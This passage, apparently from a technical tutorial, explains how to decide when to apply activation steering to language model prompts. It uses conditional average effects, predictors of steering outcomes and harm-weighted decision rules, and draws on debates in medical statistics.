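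Ablating a component can also have a larger effect than ablating random controls without the component being specific to the task. Hardy and Padó (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?*, searched six models for features that respond to ungrammatical sentences. Removing such a feature should make ungrammatical sentences more probable and leave the probability of grammatical ones unchanged. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2, ablating the selected features raised the log-probability of ungrammatical sentences by 0.26, while ablating random features lowered it by 0.02. But ablating the selected features also raised the log-probability of grammatical sentences by 0.23. Of 13 grammatical phenomena, only one in GPT-2 and none in the other five models passed all of their tests for a selective effect with statistical significance.

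## Predicting who will be harmed and steering selectively

A researcher can learn a test prompt's response type by running the prompt with and without steering and grading both answers. A company that uses the vector in a product receives new prompts whose answers nobody has graded. It could run each prompt both ways and send the right answer if it could tell which one was right. When it can't, it has to predict from what it can observe whether steering will do more good than harm.

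The *conditional average effect* is the average effect among prompts that share a visible characteristic $X$:

$$\tau(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[Y(1) - Y(0) \mid X = x\big].$$

Suppose a vector against sycophancy has these invented results on prompts where the user states an opinion and on neutral questions.

| Prompts | Share | Right unsteered | Right steered | Conditional average effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
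| Opinion | 50% | 40% | 70% | +30 points |
| Neutral | 50% | 80% | 50% | −30 points |
| **All** | **100%** | **60%** | **60%** | **0** |

Steering only the opinion prompts raises accuracy from 60% to 75%, the mean of 70% and 80%. A developer who looked only at the overall average would miss this gain and discard the vector.

A conditional average effect describes a group, whereas a response type describes a single prompt. The following response types would produce the same accuracies.

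| Prompts | Helped | Harmed | Always right | Never right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion | 40% | 10% | 30% | 20% |
| Neutral | 10% | 40% | 40% | 10% |

With these types, the selective rule still spoils the answers to 10% of the opinion prompts, and it misses the 10% of neutral prompts that steering would correct. A developer who knew every prompt's type in advance could reach 85%. More informative characteristics would narrow the gap. If $X$ described each prompt completely and the model used greedy decoding, every group would contain a single prompt, and the conditional average effect would equal that prompt's individual effect.

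The characteristic has to be observable before anyone knows the right answer. In most of Luo and colleagues' tests, the effect reversed depending on whether the user was right, but a system can't sort cases this way, because one that could tell whether the user was right would hardly need steering. Sorting mistakes also reduce the gain. If the system misclassified a tenth of each group, accuracy would be 72% instead of 75%.

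### Predicting the result from the first few tokens

Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, tested whether a model's activations early in a response predict how steering will turn out. They steered three models of 1.7 to 3 billion parameters towards 150 concepts, which ranged from using emojis to writing as a lawyer. They used the same 50 prompts for every concept and up to 45 strengths, which produced 1.4 million responses. A language model sorted the responses into three classes:

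- *under-steered*, if the answer was coherent but lacked the concept;
- *successful*, if the answer was coherent and included the concept;
- *over-steered*, if the response no longer answered the prompt coherently.

Across all strengths, between 11% and 23% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model and the type of vector.

To use their predictor, SteerBoost, the researchers let the steered model write up to six tokens. They give the prompt and those tokens to the unsteered model and compare the two sets of activations at several layers. The text is identical, so any difference comes from the steering vector. They measure, for example, how closely the change in activations aligns with the vector, and how this alignment shifts from one token to the next. A collection of decision trees predicts the class from these measurements.

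Fan and colleagues scored the predictions by macro-F1, which penalises both false alarms and missed cases, gives each class equal weight, and equals 1 for perfect predictions. For vectors built from differences between averages, the score was about 0.80 on concepts from the training data and 0.69 to 0.72 on 30 new concepts. SteerBoost recognised at least 87% of the over-steered responses. Its main error was labelling 20–37% of successes as under-steered. A developer relying on these predictions might switch steering off, or turn it up too far, on prompts where it was already working.

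For familiar concepts, much of the predictor's score comes from information about the vector rather than the prompt. Given only the vector's length and the multiplier, the predictor scored 0.68 to 0.78 on familiar concepts and 0.52 to 0.64 on new ones. Both inputs are the same for every prompt, so they can show which strengths suit a concept but not which prompts will respond.

They are also the only inputs that exist before steering begins. The others require the steered model to write at least one token, so a system that must decide beforehand can't use the full predictor. A chat system could instead generate a few steered tokens in the background and discard them if the forecast is poor. The trial could be short, because the first two tokens carried over three quarters of the predictive weight. Under greedy decoding, the prompt and the vector determine those tokens, so a researcher can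 treat the forecast as another characteristic $X$, but with sampling the forecast varies from run to run.

We cannot tell from these data whether early activations predict which successes steering will spoil. Fan and colleagues excluded every prompt-concept pair that already succeeded without steering, so the data contain no successes that steering could spoil. The over-steered class does capture one kind of harm, since most of those prompts presumably had a coherent answer before steering.

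### Selective steering compared with constant steering

Fan and colleagues also used the forecasts to choose a steering strength for each prompt. Their system ranked the available strengths by predicted chance of success, tried up to 20 in that order, and stopped when the judge approved a response. It found a successful response for about 98% as many prompts as an exhaustive search did, while generating about 11% as much text. It also succeeded more often than a method that used one strength per concept, chosen on the training data.

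This comparison favours the adaptive method, which had up to 20 attempts with feedback from a judge, while constant steering had one. The same judge decided the final score. If it wrongly approved 5% of failed responses, independently, 20 failed attempts would produce at least one false success 64% of the time. The judge's ratings agreed well with those of human raters, and its mistakes on one prompt are probably related, so the real rate of false successes should be lower. A fairer test would have people grade the chosen responses and would include prompts that already succeeded.

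Li and Li's study of tool-calling agents did include such prompts, and a classifier decided when to steer. In Phi-3.5-mini, all the harm came from the classifier's false alarms. Without them, the net gain would have been 107 decisions instead of 55. The harm from a selective rule equals the number of right answers it steers multiplied by the share of those that steering turns wrong, so a developer can reduce it with a better classifier or a gentler vector.

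### Testing a selective rule

Choosing which groups to steer creates the same bias as choosing the multiplier if the researcher then measures the gain on the same prompts. Suppose there are 20 groups of 25 prompts, and steering has a 20% chance of helping and a 20% chance of harming each prompt. The true average effect in every group is zero, but each group's estimate has a standard error of 12.6 points. A rule that steers only the groups with positive estimates will appear to raise overall success by about 5 points.

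The researcher can avoid this by using separate data for each step:

1. Use one set of prompts to form the groups or train the classifier.
2. Use another set to estimate the effect in each group and decide which groups to steer.
3. Fix the rule and measure its success on prompts from a different source.

For this last step, a researcher with paired runs only has to take the steered result for each prompt the rule would steer and the unsteered result for the rest. The researcher can use the same runs to compare the rule with always steering, never steering, and steering an equal share of prompts at random. In the example with opinion prompts, all three alternatives score 60% and the rule scores 75%, so the 15-point gain must come from choosing the right prompts to steer.

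The prompts from a different source matter because test data rarely resemble the cases that come later. Dawid and Senn (2023) make this point about clinical trials in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*. They describe an arthritis study with two nearly identical parts, in which patients on the same drug still had different results. They suggest that the sign of an effect may carry over to new patients even if its size does not, and the sign is enough to decide whether to treat.

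For steering, even the sign of the average effect can change with the mix of prompts. Suppose the vector raises accuracy by 50 points on opinion prompts where the user is wrong and lowers it by 30 points on those where the user is right. If 75% of the users in the test set are wrong, steering raises average accuracy on opinion prompts by 30 points. If only 25% of real users are wrong, steering lowers it by 10 points, and the rule does more harm than good. Fan and colleagues tested SteerBoost on new concepts, but all of their prompts came from one dataset, so we do not know how well it would work on other kinds of prompts.

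### Should harm count beyond the average?

A rule that steers whenever the conditional average effect is positive gives equal weight to correcting a wrong answer and spoiling a right one. Statisticians disagree about whether doctors should give equal weight to a life saved by treatment and a life lost to it.

In *Personalized Decision Making*, Mueller and Pearl (2022) imagine a trial in which 10% of patients die with a drug and 10% die without it. The drug may do nothing, or it may save 10% of patients and kill another 10%. If it also relieved pain, many patients would want to know which was true before taking it. Mueller and Pearl therefore want decisions to consider the probabilities of benefit and harm, which correspond to the helped and harmed shares.

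In their main example, 49% of men recover if everyone takes a drug and 21% if nobody does. A survey of men who chose for themselves adds two facts:

- 49% of all men chose the drug and recovered. This already accounts for everyone who recovers on the drug, so the men who would decline it never recover with it.
- 21% of all men declined the drug and recovered. This accounts for everyone who recovers without the drug, so the men who would choose it never recover without it.

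The drug therefore saves 49% of men and kills 21%. Women have the same trial results, but their survey data imply that the drug saves 28% of them and kills none. Mueller and Pearl conclude that men, unlike women, have reason to hesitate before taking it.

Dawid and Senn call this approach "dangerously misguided". Suppose a doctor treats only if benefit is more than three times as likely as harm. The drug would benefit 49% of the men and harm 21%, so the doctor leaves them untreated, and 21% recover instead of 49%. If the doctor could ask each man which treatment he would choose, conditional average effects would be enough to find the best policy, which is to treat the men who want the drug and leave the others untreated. Under that policy, 70% recover.

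Mueller and Pearl also want to find markers that identify the people a drug would harm, so the two sides disagree less on this point than their language suggests. For steering, the harmed share is the most accuracy that a selective rule could gain over steering every prompt. In the example with opinion and neutral prompts, steering harms 25% of all prompts, which is the difference between 60% accuracy with constant steering and 85% with perfect selection. A large harmed share is a good reason to look for a better rule, even if harm gets no extra weight.

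Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, distinguish two meanings of harm. Counterfactual harm means that a treated patient does worse than they would have done untreated. Interventionist harm means that treatment lowers the expected outcome for patients with the same relevant characteristics. They say they promote neither approach, but they raise several problems with policies based on counterfactual harm. More people will generally die under such policies, and nobody can check a policy's success directly because the response types are unobservable. If the data give only bounds, the decision may also depend on how the analyst resolves the ambiguity.

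*Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (Sarvet and Stensrud, 2024) argues that the two approaches always agree on whether a treatment does harm. Kallus's bounds show how this can happen, because the lower bound on the harmed share is above zero only if the success rate falls in some group. Someone with one run per prompt can therefore prove harm only by finding a group with a negative conditional average effect. This agreement does not settle how much harm to accept where the average effect is positive.

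### Rules that weigh harm more heavily

Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang (2022), in *Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities*, study rules that give harm and benefit different weights. Suppose a corrected answer is worth 1, a spoiled one costs $w$, and steering itself costs nothing. Their rule then steers a group if

$$p_{\text{helped}}(x) > w\,p_{\text{harmed}}(x), \qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad \tau(x) > (w-1)\,p_{\text{harmed}}(x).$$

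If $w=1$, only the conditional average effect matters. If $w$ is larger, two groups with the same average effect can require different decisions. Suppose steering helps 40% of one group and harms 10%, while it helps 60% of another and harms 30%. The average effect is 30 points in both groups, but the rule is to steer the first for any $w$ below 4 and the second only if $w$ is below 2.

For patients, the share harmed is unknown, so Ben-Michael and colleagues choose the rule with the smallest worst-case loss relative to a comparison policy, such as treating nobody. They applied this method to an invasive heart procedure, and the rules varied substantially with the weights and the comparison policy. *Sharp sensitivity bounds and maximin policy learning under violations of principal ignorability* (Park, Lu and Yang, 2026) chooses the policy with the best worst-case outcome among compliers.

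A decision often doesn't require knowing the exact share of people harmed. Watson and Beckers (2026), in *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*, point out that an upper limit on that share can be enough to justify treatment. Their example, which Dawid and Senn had used to show how uncertain the harmed share can remain, has a harmed share between 0 and 12% and an average effect of 28 points. Even if harm counts three times as much as benefit, treatment is justified, because the extra weight on harm subtracts at most $2 \times 12 = 24$ points from the average effect.

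### Russian roulette and sampled answers

Gelman and Mikhaeil (2024), in *Russian roulette*, test harm-weighted rules on a choice between two guns, one that kills the player with probability 1/6 and one that kills with probability 1/7. If the two guns' outcomes are independent, switching to the safer gun has a 6/42 chance of saving the player and a 5/42 chance of killing a player who would otherwise have lived. If harm counts double, the weighted harm of switching is 10/42, which exceeds the benefit of 6/42, so the rule favors the more dangerous gun.

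A developer could make the same mistake with sampled text. Suppose steering raises a prompt's success rate from 5/6 to 6/7. If the developer pairs unrelated steered and unsteered runs, the helped and harmed shares will be 6/42 and 5/42, and a rule with $w=2$ will reject an improvement. Gelman and Mikhaeil suggest calculating each unit's probability of success before applying the extra weight. A prompt then counts as harmed only if steering lowers its success rate.

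Gelman and Mikhaeil contrast the guns with two snakebite antidotes, each of which fails in people with a particular genetic condition. Changing antidotes would kill specific people whom the old one would have saved. Prompts harmed under greedy decoding are similar, because the same prompts fail every time. But Gelman and Mikhaeil also imagine a company that loses the customers whose Social Security numbers are divisible by 6 if it does nothing, or by 7 if it intervenes. The losses are fixed in advance, but nothing relevant distinguishes the customers. A greedy answer that changes because two tokens were nearly tied is much the same, and it is hard to see why that change should get extra weight.

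*An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (Koch, Imai and Strzalecki, 2026) defends harm-weighted rules. It proves that such preferences are consistent if they apply to both potential outcomes together, not just the one that occurs. It also argues that the roulette result looks absurd because of its setting, since with the same numbers a judge might reasonably refuse to impose bail that would prevent rearrest for 14% of defendants and cause it for 12%. It objects that averaging first, as Gelman and Mikhaeil propose, is ambiguous and can remove the special weight on harm.

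This defence shows that a developer may consistently hold such preferences, but not that unlucky random draws deserve extra weight. Watson and Beckers note that when outcomes are random, the calculated probability of harm is usually positive even if treatment improves everyone's chances. They suggest choosing the weight by reference to the apparent harm from an ineffective treatment. For steering, that treatment would be the zero vector, whose apparent harm comes entirely from chance.

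### Which objections survive paired runs

Researchers can observe response types on graded test prompts through paired, repeatable runs with and without steering, which answers the objection that nobody can observe them. They can then check whether a rule for steering selectively reduced the number harmed. Dawid and Senn themselves make an exception for systems understood well enough to predict both outcomes in advance. A new prompt does not qualify, because nobody has established which answers are right.

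Their ethical objection does not depend on what anyone can observe. If steering would help 60% of a group and harm 30%, a developer who sets $w=3$ will leave the model unsteered and give up 30 points of accuracy.

Another remaining problem is that the recommendation depends on which version the developer deployed first. Suppose steering helps 40% of prompts and harms 30%, and $w=2$. The rule advises against switching steering on, because 40% is less than twice 30%. If steering is already on, switching it off would help 30% and harm 40%, so the rule advises against that too. Favouring the deployed version may be reasonable if customers have built software around its answers, but for a new user a wrong answer is just as bad whether or not the old model would also have given one. If some errors are especially dangerous, such as a wrong medicine dose, the developer can give them a lower score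 in $Y$ and maximise the average.

Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, describe a problem that arises with three or more options. In their tuberculosis example, strong antibiotics benefit at least as many patients as they harm compared with no treatment, and weak antibiotics do the same compared with strong ones. Yet weak antibiotics harm more patients than they benefit compared with no treatment. The same can happen with three steering strengths, even if the researcher knows every outcome. Here are invented quality ratings, where 3 is best.

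| Prompt | Weak | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 1 |

Medium steering beats weak on two of the three prompts, strong beats medium on two, and weak beats strong on two. A developer who always switched to a setting that improved more prompts than it worsened would keep cycling through the three settings. Comparing average ratings avoids this, and here the averages are tied.

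With right-or-wrong outcomes, such a circle cannot occur if $w$ is at least 1. An answer that is right under weak steering and wrong under strong steering must have become wrong either between weak and medium or between medium and strong. The harmed share for the whole change is therefore at most the sum of the harmed shares for the two steps, while the average effects add up exactly. If both steps pass the rule, then going directly from weak to strong passes it too.
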